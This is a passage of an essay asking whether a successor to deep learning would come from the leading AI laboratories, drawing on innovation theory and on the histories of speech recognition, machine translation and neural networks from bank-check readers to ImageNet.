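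The idea of a foothold fits research methods least well. An entrant needs sales to survive, but a method needs only a few people who keep working on it, and universities can pay them for decades. A foothold market can still speed up a method's development. Bell Labs, the research arm of America's telephone monopoly, developed the transistor in the 1940s to replace vacuum tubes in communications networks. According to *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth* (Anthony, 2025), transistors sold first in hearing aids, where small size and low heat mattered most. Those sales paid for further development, and transistors took decades to reach the networks. An incumbent invented the transistor and a marginal market helped it mature, so we could not tell from a foothold alone who will find a successor to deep learning.

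### Copying a method and keeping the customers

Seagate got no better at making small drives when its rivals improved theirs. But a research method improves through papers and shared code that incumbents can use too. Incumbents can also hire the method's inventors or buy their company. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj conclude that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep rivals out of generative AI for long. They still expect a few firms to dominate, because those firms control complementary assets, the things besides an idea that a company needs to profit from it. The paper lists six: computing power, the capacity to run models for users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate.

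The economist David Teece developed this idea in 1986. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) tested a version of it on four industries over 26 years. Rothaermel and Hill predicted that when a new technology made incumbents' research skills obsolete, incumbents as a group would decline if newcomers could buy everything else they needed on the open market, but would do better than before if newcomers needed specialized assets that the incumbents held. The results broadly supported both predictions.

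Electronic calculators illustrate the first situation. They rarely needed servicing and any office retailer could sell them, so the old manufacturers' service networks lost their value. The CT scanner illustrates the second, because EMI lacked the reputation for quality and service that GE already had with hospitals. Biotechnology firms also needed specialized assets, and the large drug companies that held them could form alliances and share the profits.

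A successor to deep learning could resemble either the calculator or the scanner. The laboratories would keep their users and business contracts whatever the method, but the value of their private data and data centers would depend on how much of each the new method needed.

### When old skills stop working

Incumbents that can read about a new method may still be bad at using it. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technical changes into competence-enhancing ones, which build on what existing firms know, and competence-destroying ones, which require new skills and knowledge. They expected competence-destroying changes to bring in more new firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of their study, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, evidence from airlines, cement and minicomputers supported their main hypotheses, though the airlines had gone through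 no competence-destroying change.

A true successor would make some of the laboratories' tools and skills obsolete. Their chips are good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks use, their software calculates gradients, and their engineers know how to keep enormous training runs stable. A method based on local rules between neurons would not need the gradient software and might run poorly on the chips. The laboratories' skills in collecting data, testing models and serving millions of users would still be useful.

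However, *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of two changes in anticancer drug research, argues that a firm's access to new skills matters as well as the skills it loses. Frontier laboratories have unusually good access because they can afford to hire almost any researcher in the field.

A subtler danger comes from changes that leave most of a firm's knowledge intact. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) uses its title term for a change in how a product's parts work together that keeps the idea behind each part. For a maker of ceiling fans, central air conditioning would be a radical innovation, while a portable fan would be an architectural one because it still has a blade and a motor, but they affect each other differently.

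Their main evidence comes from the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. By 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer and shine light through it. Contact can damage the mask, so newer machines left a small gap between mask and wafer. The mechanism that set the gap had hardly mattered before, but now it had to be very precise. Kasper fitted a slightly modified version of its old mechanism, and when customers complained, it blamed errors elsewhere in their process. When Canon introduced a much better machine, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA, a later leader, made the same judgment about the Nikon machine that would overtake it.

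Kasper's mistake was to misunderstand the new technology it adopted, whereas Seagate understood the 3.5-inch drive and chose not to sell it. Henderson's later research on the same industry suggests that a bigger budget doesn't fix Kasper's problem. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, she found that established firms invested heavily in new technologies but were less successful at exploiting them.

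A laboratory could make Kasper's mistake by judging a new method with tests and settings developed for the old one. Henderson and Clark describe a carmaker whose engineers used their usual methods to design a hood in a new, lighter steel, and found that it vibrated with the engine. Those methods had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody knew quite why. Much of the training of large networks relies on similar rules of thumb, and a team that applied them to a different kind of learner might get poor results and blame the learner.

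There are two reasons to expect the laboratories to do better than Kasper. They can run a published method's code and compare results, while Kasper had to work out Canon's design from the finished machine. A method without gradient descent would also be a radical innovation, and Henderson and Clark say these are usually obvious. Engineers seem more likely to repeat Kasper's mistake with a hybrid or an unfamiliar network design, which they could take for a minor variation on what they already have. The senior researchers who judge proposals may also resist a new method because they made their names in deep learning and would be beginners again, but this is hard to separate from honest doubt about an unproven idea.

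### The transformer at Google and OpenAI

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the company used it in its existing products. By 2019, Google was using a transformer called BERT to help interpret search queries. OpenAI used the design to train its GPT series of language models. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not offer it widely. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Azoulay and colleagues cite reports of more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

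Google opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. It combined its two main AI research groups the next month, announced the Gemini models in December, and later renamed the chatbot Gemini. In a 2024 deal, it licensed technology from the startup Character.AI and rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the startup and one of the transformer's inventors.

Christensen's theory explains the delay fairly well. The first ChatGPT often stated falsehoods, which made it worse than a search engine for many purposes, and it didn't come with search advertising, Google's main source of income. Horn (2024), in *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?*, saw the main danger to Google as an initially inferior product that improves and that Google can't make money from. Google also had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a small company did. We can't tell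 from public evidence how much each consideration counted.

Google had invented the method and was already using it, so its hesitation was about a product. RCA similarly left portable transistor radios to Sony. Henderson and Clark report that RCA's engineers built a prototype in the mid-1950s, and that Sony's radios used technology licensed from RCA for years, yet RCA had great difficulty matching them. Google caught up much faster. The transformer was competence-enhancing for Google because it already had the researchers, its own AI chips and the data centers.

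Complementary assets therefore explain the outcome better than disruption does. They also help explain how OpenAI grew so large, since it got its computing power through a partnership with Microsoft, much as biotechnology firms relied on drug companies. Google's recovery may still be incomplete. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Google's many established products as "more of an entanglement than a leg up" and OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining AI.

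This is limited evidence about a successor to deep learning, because the transformer was a change within deep learning and Google could reuse nearly everything it knew. A laboratory that had to catch up on a competence-destroying method might take much longer than a year.

### What Christensen's followers classify

Horn, a co-founder of the Christensen Institute, argues that whether generative AI is disruptive depends on the business model that uses it. He considers it mostly a sustaining innovation for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though a cheap new kind of school built around AI might be disruptive. Anthony applies a similar test to the laboratories and finds that bigger technology companies could easily copy the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless that changes, he expects the two laboratories to have "finite lives as standalone providers".

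Ojomo (2025), in *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, expects AI to follow the disruptive path, starting with narrow assistive tasks and moving up to the core work of many industries. But Ojomo puts ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in the same category and treats existing ways of working as the incumbents, so he does not predict which AI company or learning method will win.

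DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose inexpensive models surprised American competitors in January 2025, comes closest to a textbook case of disruption. In *Why DeepSeek shouldn't have been a surprise*, Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu (2025) say that disruption theory could have predicted a challenger offering adequate performance at low cost. *How a 30-Year-Old Chart Explains Intel's Fall, Nvidia's Rise, and DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, also calls it low-end disruption. A footnote adds that DeepSeek's strength came from pushing known techniques to their limits, without a groundbreaking new architecture. If DeepSeek had displaced OpenAI, a different firm would have led the field with the same method.

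Mukunda (2026) thinks the theory suits AI companies especially well, because their costs are extreme and cheap alternatives trail the best models by only months. He excludes artificial general intelligence, which he says would be a discontinuous leap, because Christensen described continuous and incremental innovation. By the same reasoning, the theory would not cover the sudden breakthrough that Byrnes expects, though it could cover a method that improved for years in a niche.

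## How statistical methods replaced hand-written rules in speech and translation

Speech recognition and machine translation have each changed their dominant method more than once, and there are good records of who funded the work, who objected and how well the systems performed. In 1970 most researchers in both fields relied on hand-written rules. A specialist would study how English speakers run words together, or where adjectives go in French, and write that knowledge into a program. Over the next four decades both fields turned to methods that estimate probabilities from recordings and texts.

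### Harpy and the ARPA program

In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started a five-year speech program, with a budget that EBSCO puts at $15 million. The goal was a system that could handle connected speech, without pauses between words, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It had to misunderstand less than 10 percent of what people said, using about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

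Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met these goals in 1976. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reported that it handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words with a word error rate of 3 percent and misunderstood 5 percent of requests. It also ran about ten times faster than the goals required. Its designers had put what they knew about grammar and pronunciation into one large network, in which every path was a permitted sentence. The program compared the sound with stored templates along these paths and dropped any path that matched much worse than the best one.

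Harpy's network came from Dragon, which James Baker, a graduate student at the same university, had demonstrated in 1974. Dragon attached a probability to each step and searched every path. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for the older Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains that he compared the two designs and built a hybrid that kept Dragon's network but not its transition probabilities. Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group, remembered Dragon as clearly the best of the ARPA systems, but Harpy did better in Reddy's figures from the time.

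### IBM's noisy channel

IBM started its own speech research in 1972 because it feared something like overshoot. Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company worried computers would become so powerful that nobody would need better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power. Only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech, and Jelinek himself came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines.

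His group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. If *A* is the recorded sound and *W* a possible sentence, the program looks for the *W* with the highest value of

P(*A* given *W*) × P(*W*).

The acoustic model estimates the first probability, which is how likely that sound would be if the speaker had said those words. The language model estimates the second, which is how likely anyone is to say those words at all.

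IBM's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats a word as a chain of states, each roughly one speech sound. Suppose that "me" has the states M and E, and that at each moment the speaker is equally likely to stay in a state or move on. M produces a hum 80 percent of the time and E produces one 10 percent of the time. Otherwise they produce a vowel. If the microphone picks up hum, hum, vowel, the speaker could have gone through M, M, E or through M, E, E:

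M, M, E: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144

M, E, E: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018

The probabilities of all the paths add up to 0.162. To save time, IBM's program searched for only the single best path, which here has a probability of 0.144. The program divided speech into hundredths of a second and sorted each slice into one of 200 kinds of sound. The states are called "hidden" because the program observes only the sounds.

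For the language model, a linguist in the group had promised to "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead estimated each word's probability from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in office correspondence. Many ordinary sequences never appeared in the sample, so the group blended these counts with counts of pairs and single words. The language model can overrule the acoustic model, as in this invented example:

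| | "Nail the letter" | "Mail the letter" |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic probability | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Language-model probability | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Product | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The recording sounds slightly more like "nail", but "mail" wins by a factor of about 33.

IBM's dictation system, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words in the mid-1980s. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987) raised it to 20,000 in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*. This version recognized more than 95 percent of the words in office correspondence. But users had to pause between words and, according to Tech Monitor, first spend 20 minutes training the system to their voices.

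Tangora would have failed ARPA's test of connected speech, but it let people say whatever they liked within a large vocabulary. Harpy's fixed grammar ruled that out, and an office might pay for it. This is close to Christensen's pattern, except that the money came from IBM's research budget and not from customers. Baker and his wife Janet, who had both worked in Jelinek's group, founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Their dictation software was a real foothold, but it reached the market in 1990, after hidden Markov models had spread through the research laboratories.

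### Shared tests

ARPA's support for speech research lapsed for about ten years after the Harpy program. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne of DARPA with restarting it in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation, and say that no other kind of program could have won funding in America then. Teams worked on the same task with the same data, and DARPA compared their results. The usual score was

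word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken.

According to a 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, these tests began as a guard against fraud. Their most important effects may have been easier entry to the field for newcomers and faster communication between researchers.

Carnegie Mellon, the home of Harpy, built its next major system, Sphinx, on hidden Markov models in 1987. A successor to Sphinx had the best accuracy in DARPA's 1992 test, so the leading institution for hand-written rules stayed successful after the method lost its position. Overshoot also played no part. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made over ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly read speech. Neural networks later replaced much of the statistical method in speech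 recognition.

### Systran and the ALPAC report

Machine translation grew out of the American government's wish to read Soviet science. In 1966 a government committee, ALPAC, concluded that useful machine translation neither existed nor was in prospect. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) explains that readers took about twice as long over raw machine output as over a good human translation, so the committee calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The government also had more translators than it needed. ALPAC estimated spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins thinks only $12 million to $13 million of that went to American machine translation research. Most federal funding for the field then stopped for about twenty years.

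The US Air Force nevertheless installed a rule-based Russian-to-English system called Systran in 1969. Its inventor, Peter Toma, had little faith in linguistic theory and built what computers of the day could run. *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott, 1993) describes how the program looked up words and idioms, determined each word's part of speech, and found the boundaries of clauses and the links between words. It then chose equivalents and arranged them in the target language's word order. When an early English-to-French version translated "on the other hand" as *sur l'autre main*, taking "hand" literally, developers added the correct phrase, *d'autre part*, to the dictionary.

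In 1976 the European Commission assigned six translators, including Pigott, to work on Systran. The other five left after two months because they saw little future in it. By 1993 Systran was translating almost 1,500 texts a month at the Commission. Rule-based translation had found the kind of foothold Christensen describes, since it was worse than a human translator but fast enough to be useful. The statistical method would have to compete with an established product.

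### How Candide learned from paired sentences

Jelinek's group began working on translation in 1987. When it submitted its first results to a major conference the next year, an anonymous reviewer wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." The reviewer added that experts had recognized the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950. In *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney (2012) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 remark that the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless" notion, and says most experts in language processing agreed. Defenders of hand-written rules saw the statistical approach early and dismissed it, as Seagate did with the 3.5-inch drive.

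IBM's translation system, Candide, used the same formula as its speech recognizer. For a French sentence *F*, it looked for the English sentence *E* with the highest P(*F* given *E*) × P(*E*). The language model, P(*E*), again favored good English. Candide learned the translation probabilities from translated text, such as the debates that the Canadian parliament published in both languages. In *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994) used 2,205,733 pairs of sentences, mostly from those debates.

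Nobody had marked which French word went with which English one, so the simplest of Candide's models worked this out by repeated guessing. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the car" with *la voiture*. It starts by giving each of the three French words a probability of 1/3 as a translation of any English word. Each French word in a pair then adds a count of 1, split between the pair's two English words in proportion to the current probabilities. "The" receives 1/2 from *la* in each pair, and 1/2 each from *maison* and *voiture*. Dividing these counts by their total of 2 gives new probabilities for translating "the", which are 1/2 for *la* and 1/4 for each of the others.

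In the next round, the model assigns two-thirds of the count for *maison* to "house" and only one-third to "the", because "the" now has a better match in *la*. The probability of *la* for "the" rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and that of *maison* for "house" from 1/2 to 4/7. More rounds push both toward 1. This procedure, called expectation-maximization, never makes the model fit the training sentences worse.

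Later models allowed for changes in word order and for English words that produce several French ones, as "not" produces *ne* and *pas*. Training took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen IBM workstations, or ten days if they shared the work equally. Candide also had hand-written parts, such as rules that translated names and numbers and rearranged sentences to make the two languages more alike.

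ARPA paid for three translation projects, including Candide, and had outside judges compare their output with commercial systems. Judges rated fluency, which is how well the English reads, and adequacy, which is how much of the meaning survives. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
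| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide produced better English than Systran but lost more of the meaning. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) also reports a January 1994 test of how well readers could answer questions about the translated articles. Candide scored 0.781, ahead of Systran's 0.684 but behind the 0.851 of XLT, another commercial system. Although XLT also beat Candide on fluency and adequacy, a statistical system trained mostly on one parliament's debates was already competitive with commercial products such as Systran, which had been in development for decades.

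Candide might have found paying users among translators. In 1993, translators who started from its drafts took 62.5 percent of the time they needed to translate alone, though White and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on the translator's skill and the editing software. IBM still described the system as experimental in 1994. By then Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, two of its main creators, had left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

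### Google drops Systran, then its own system

Google, another large company, eventually took statistical translation to the mass market. It had been licensing Systran for its free translation service while Franz Och, a German researcher, built a statistical replacement. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) announced a first version for Arabic and English. DARPA was a major funder of statistical translation, and MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s'il vous plait* notes that the agency ran tests in Arabic and Chinese. Government demand for translation of those languages gave researchers something like a niche.

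By October 2007 Google had replaced Systran altogether. Och said in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that the best systems kept hundreds of gigabytes of data in memory, and that Google's software for spreading work over many computers had helped build them. Google could also find human translations on the web and in the books it was scanning. Microsoft had used its own data-driven system for technical manuals but still relied on Systran for most of its public service, according to Google Operating System's *Microsoft Launches Translation Service* (2007).

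Systran had taken part in the same ARPA tests as Candide, so it almost certainly knew about the new method. It lost Google's business but survived, and later added statistical methods of its own. Google, which displaced it, was new to translation but already a giant in web search, with the text and computing power that the method needed. Google gave the product away to a huge audience instead of starting in a modest market and moving up. By 2012, it was translating roughly as much text each day as a million books contain (Google, 2012).

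The next change took about two years. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google trained one neural network to read a sentence and another to write its translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal, let the second network draw on different source words as it wrote. This early form of attention served the same purpose as Candide's word alignments but didn't need a separate model.

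Researchers by then used an automatic score called BLEU, from 0 to 100, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The Montreal system scored lower than a standard statistical system on English to French, 28.45 to 33.30, mainly because its vocabulary was too small. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.15 and the statistical system 35.63. Google's network scored 34.8 on the same English-to-French test, where the best statistical system had reached 37.0. Neural translation therefore began roughly level with statistical translation.

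In September 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural one, starting with Chinese to English. Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that human raters found 60 percent fewer errors on average in the neural system's translations than in the statistical system's. The test used isolated, simple sentences, so the gain on ordinary text may have been smaller. Neural translation had no niche market of its own, and Google, the leading company, adopted it before any newcomer could use it to take the main market.

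### A large company and a public scoreboard

IBM was one of the largest companies of its day, so its success with statistical methods counts against the idea that a new method must develop outside big firms. But neither speech nor translation was IBM's main business, and progress in them promised to sell more computers. A frontier laboratory that funded a rival to its own language models would be in a different position. IBM's closest counterpart today may be a chip maker such as Nvidia, which can profit from a new method as long as the method needs a lot of computing. Google's switch to neural methods is better evidence that a leader will replace its own method, but it put few sales at risk because the new system served the same users through the same service.

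DARPA's money and tests also did much of what a foothold market does in Christensen's theory, by supporting unfinished methods and showing rivals which ones were improving. But customers in a foothold market value a product for a different strength, while a shared test usually scores every system on the same one. Candide benefited because the judges scored fluency separately. If they had scored only adequacy, it would have looked worse than Systran. A successor to deep learning that did worse on every accepted benchmark would get little help from public tests, unless somebody first paid for a test of what it did well.

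## How deep learning rose through handwriting, speech and vision

Reading bank checks was an early task that suited neural networks, because a machine could be worth buying even if it read only some of the checks. In the 1990s clerks still typed in the amounts, and they could handle the checks the machine couldn't read. According to LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, an automatic reader paid for itself once it could read half of all checks with less than 1 percent error.

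### Reading bank checks

Yann LeCun's group at AT&T built its reader around a convolutional network, a design which assumes that a useful detail, such as the end of a pen stroke, can turn up anywhere in a picture. Each unit in the first layer looks at one small patch, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the network has to learn each detail only once. In LeNet-5, the group's network of the late 1990s, the first layer has six detectors. Each one covers 5 × 5 pixels, which takes 25 weights and a constant, and works at 28 × 28 positions:

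adjustable values: 6 × (25 + 1) = 156

connections: 156 × 28 × 28 = 122,304

Later layers combine details from earlier layers at a coarser resolution. The network had about 345,000 connections but only 60,000 adjustable values, and it took two or three days to train on a single processor.

The check reader found the places where the amount might be and cut the writing there into possible characters in several ways. LeNet-5 scored each piece, and the program kept the best-scoring string that made a valid amount. If confidence in the answer was low, the program passed the check to a clerk. On 646 machine-printed business checks, it read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. The group's previous system had rejected 31 percent with the same share of errors, so the new one cut the number of checks left to clerks almost in half.

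Reading checks suited a neural network. The group had 500,000 labeled images of characters and could shrink each one to the same small size to fit the network's fixed number of inputs. Mistakes were tolerable because checks could be rejected, and the finished network took little computation to run.

NCR, a bank equipment maker then owned by AT&T, built the check reader into its products, and American banks began using it in June 1996. It was soon reading millions of checks, though LeCun and colleagues give that figure per day in one place and per month in another.

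This machine was a sustaining innovation for NCR, which was already selling check readers. In an independent test in 1995, it did better than its commercial rivals, and a large share of commercial character readers already used neural networks. It did resemble a foothold in that it was worse than a clerk and banks bought it to save money.

### The years out of favor

The method that many researchers came to prefer, the support vector machine (SVM), came largely from the same AT&T laboratory, where its chief inventor, Vladimir Vapnik, worked. An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with the training examples that determine the boundary, called support vectors:

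score = constant + sum over support vectors of (weight × similarity to the new picture)

The sign of the score determines the class. A standard program can compute the single best set of weights, whereas gradient descent in a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best weights and needs a lot of tuning.

LeCun's group compared LeNet-5 with support vector machines (SVMs) on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeNet-5 got 0.8 percent of the test digits wrong when the group added slightly distorted copies to the training data. Ordinary SVMs got 1.1 to 1.4 percent wrong, and an improved one matched the 0.8 percent. The SVMs' results were impressive because an SVM has no built-in information about images and would do equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. But an ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications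 to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. A slimmed-down version needed only 60 percent more than LeNet-5 and got 1.1 percent wrong.

Neural networks had fallen out of academic fashion by 2000. That year the organizers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that named support vector machines (SVMs) were more likely to be. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft Research recalled this in their 2003 paper *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, and wrote that people thought training a network took "arcane black magic". Their own simple convolutional network got 0.4 percent of the MNIST handwritten digits wrong, the best result they knew of, compared with 0.6 percent for the best SVM.

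Much of that lead came from the training data. Simard and colleagues had bent and stretched the digits to imitate an unsteady hand. With the simpler distortions that the SVM's developers had used, their network got 0.6 percent wrong, the same as the SVM. Anyone choosing between the methods in 2003 would have seen a tie on small black-and-white digits, and an SVM was easier to train.

A few groups, including Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, kept working on networks with many layers, with help from a Canadian research institute. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues popularized pre-training, in which each layer first learns, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the whole network. Dahl and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, credit pre-training with a "resurgence of interest" in deeper networks.

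### Handwriting contests and telephone speech

In 2009 Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber won three contests in reading connected handwriting, in Arabic, French and Farsi. Connected script is hard to cut into letters, but their recurrent network learned to find the letters from images of whole words and their spellings, without anyone separating the letters first. Unlike LeNet-5, it could also take words of any length. The organizers supplied the labeled examples. The vocabulary was often small (the Arabic contest used the names of Tunisian towns), so checking the output against a list of permitted words could correct many mistakes.

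Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton tried deep networks on speech in the same year. Their task was phone recognition, which means identifying the individual sounds in a recording. Phone recognizers weren't sold as products, but the task was convenient for experiments. The standard collection of recordings, TIMIT, held only a few hours of sentences read aloud, and experts had already marked every sound. Each short window of sound gave the same number of inputs, and one graphics processor could train the network in a reasonable time. The networks outperformed most established methods, and speech researchers at large companies took an interest.

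The network didn't have to replace the whole speech recognizer. The hidden Markov models in existing systems used a mixture of bell curves to score how well a slice of sound fits each state. A network instead estimates the probability of each state from the sound. Dividing by how common the state is gives the score that the old system needs:

score = P(state given sound) ÷ P(state)

Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but the first accounts for 10 percent of speech and the second for 2 percent. Dividing each probability by the state's frequency gives scores of 6 and 15, so the sound fits the rarer state better. The rest of the recognizer could stay unchanged, and the networks entered speech recognition as one part of a hybrid system.

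Microsoft applied this hybrid to a much harder task. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained networks with up to nine hidden layers on more than 300 hours of speech to distinguish more than 9,000 states. On a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent. On four other tasks that were less like the training data, errors fell by 22 to 28 percent.

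Earlier networks of this kind, trained on tens of hours of speech, had cut errors by only 16 percent. The tasks differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, but it suggested that more recordings and more chips would help. By 2012 Google was using deep networks for voice search on its phones, and researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported how well the method worked.

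### From traffic signs to ImageNet

Dan Cireșan and others in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won a German contest in recognizing traffic signs in 2011, making fewer mistakes than the human volunteers. The contest used tens of thousands of labeled photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Each photograph showed one sign, which the group could resize to a small square. Signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and the answers were not used to control a car. The group trained its convolutional networks on graphics processors, which can do the many identical multiplications in such a network at once.

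This was one of four computer vision contests that Schmidhuber's group won with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, according to Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. None of them persuaded the field at large. The contest that did was the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010 with about 1.2 million photographs for training and a thousand categories. An entry could make five guesses for each photograph:

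top-5 error = photographs with the right label in none of the five guesses ÷ all test photographs

No deep network entered in the first two years. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, in Toronto, entered one now called AlexNet. Its error was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The more famous figure of 15.3 percent is for a version trained on additional images.

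AlexNet was recognizably a descendant of LeNet-5 but had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017). They cropped every photograph to the same size and used simple units with a single bend in their output. In a smaller test, a network of these units learned about six times faster than one made of units with the usual S-shaped output.

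ImageNet's scoring also allowed for mistakes, because a network had five guesses per image. But the labels were most important for the networks. Earlier collections had mostly held tens of thousands of labeled images, too few to train a network of AlexNet's size. ImageNet's organizers had paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the photographs.

The figures below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the challenge's organizers, and, for later years, from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

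| Year | Winner | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with two universities | hand-designed features and an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features and SVMs | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a startup | convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | convolutional network | 6.7% |
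| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | convolutional network | 3.57% |

The older methods had almost stopped improving by 2012. Xerox entered again that year and had an error rate of 27.1 percent, slightly worse than its winning result of the year before, although the test had changed. A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

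### Was this a disruption?

Much of the story fits Christensen. Most computer vision researchers thought that vision systems needed careful design by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, at about the time of AlexNet, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Meanwhile, neural networks were reading checks and improving. LeNet-1, designed in 1989, got 1.7 percent of the MNIST digits wrong. The error rate fell to 0.8 percent with LeNet-5, to 0.4 percent in 2003, and to under 0.3 percent by 2012. Neural networks then moved up to harder tasks and displaced the leading method there.

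The comparison is weaker where money is concerned. Seagate's sales of desktop drives paid for better desktop drives, but there is little sign that check readers paid for AlexNet. University salaries and research grants kept the method going through most of the years between. The foothold market that mattered most was arguably video games, whose players paid for the development of fast graphics chips without any thought of neural networks. (Hooker's "hardware lottery" describes luck of this kind.)

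Deep networks were not a cheap substitute either. They had always been slow to train, and AlexNet used a lot of data and graphics-card computing power by the academic standards of the day. According to OpenAI figures cited by Dotan and Milli, the computation used to train the leading networks doubled every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. LeNet-5 needed less computation to run than an SVM, an advantage that a low-end product should have. But this had little to do with its descendants' success in 2012, which came from their greater accuracy.

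Researchers in speech and vision already cared about accuracy, which they usually measured by word error rate and top-5 error. In 2011 and 2012, deep networks beat the established methods on these measures at the first serious large-scale attempt. In Christensen's terms, the networks were a sustaining innovation, the kind that favors established firms.

Dotan and Milli give a reason to doubt that the measure was so neutral. ImageNet began as a "taster" run beside PASCAL VOC, a better-established contest that had 20 categories and under 20,000 images in 2010. Some researchers saw no point in a thousand categories when programs couldn't yet recognize one kind of object well. Scoring programs without counting the data and computation they used favors a method that needs a lot of both. After 2012 people took it for granted that progress meant doing well when both were plentiful, and Dotan and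 Milli argue that this standard became accepted at the same time as deep learning won by it.

ImageNet probably sped up the shift to deep learning more than it caused it. The contest did reward what deep networks were good at, and if the field had gone on ranking methods by how well they learned from a few hundred pictures, the SVM might have stayed ahead for years. But ImageNet's designers didn't choose a large dataset to help neural networks, since no deep network entered the contest for two years. Companies with huge collections of photographs and recordings would also have wanted the most accurate program even without a contest.

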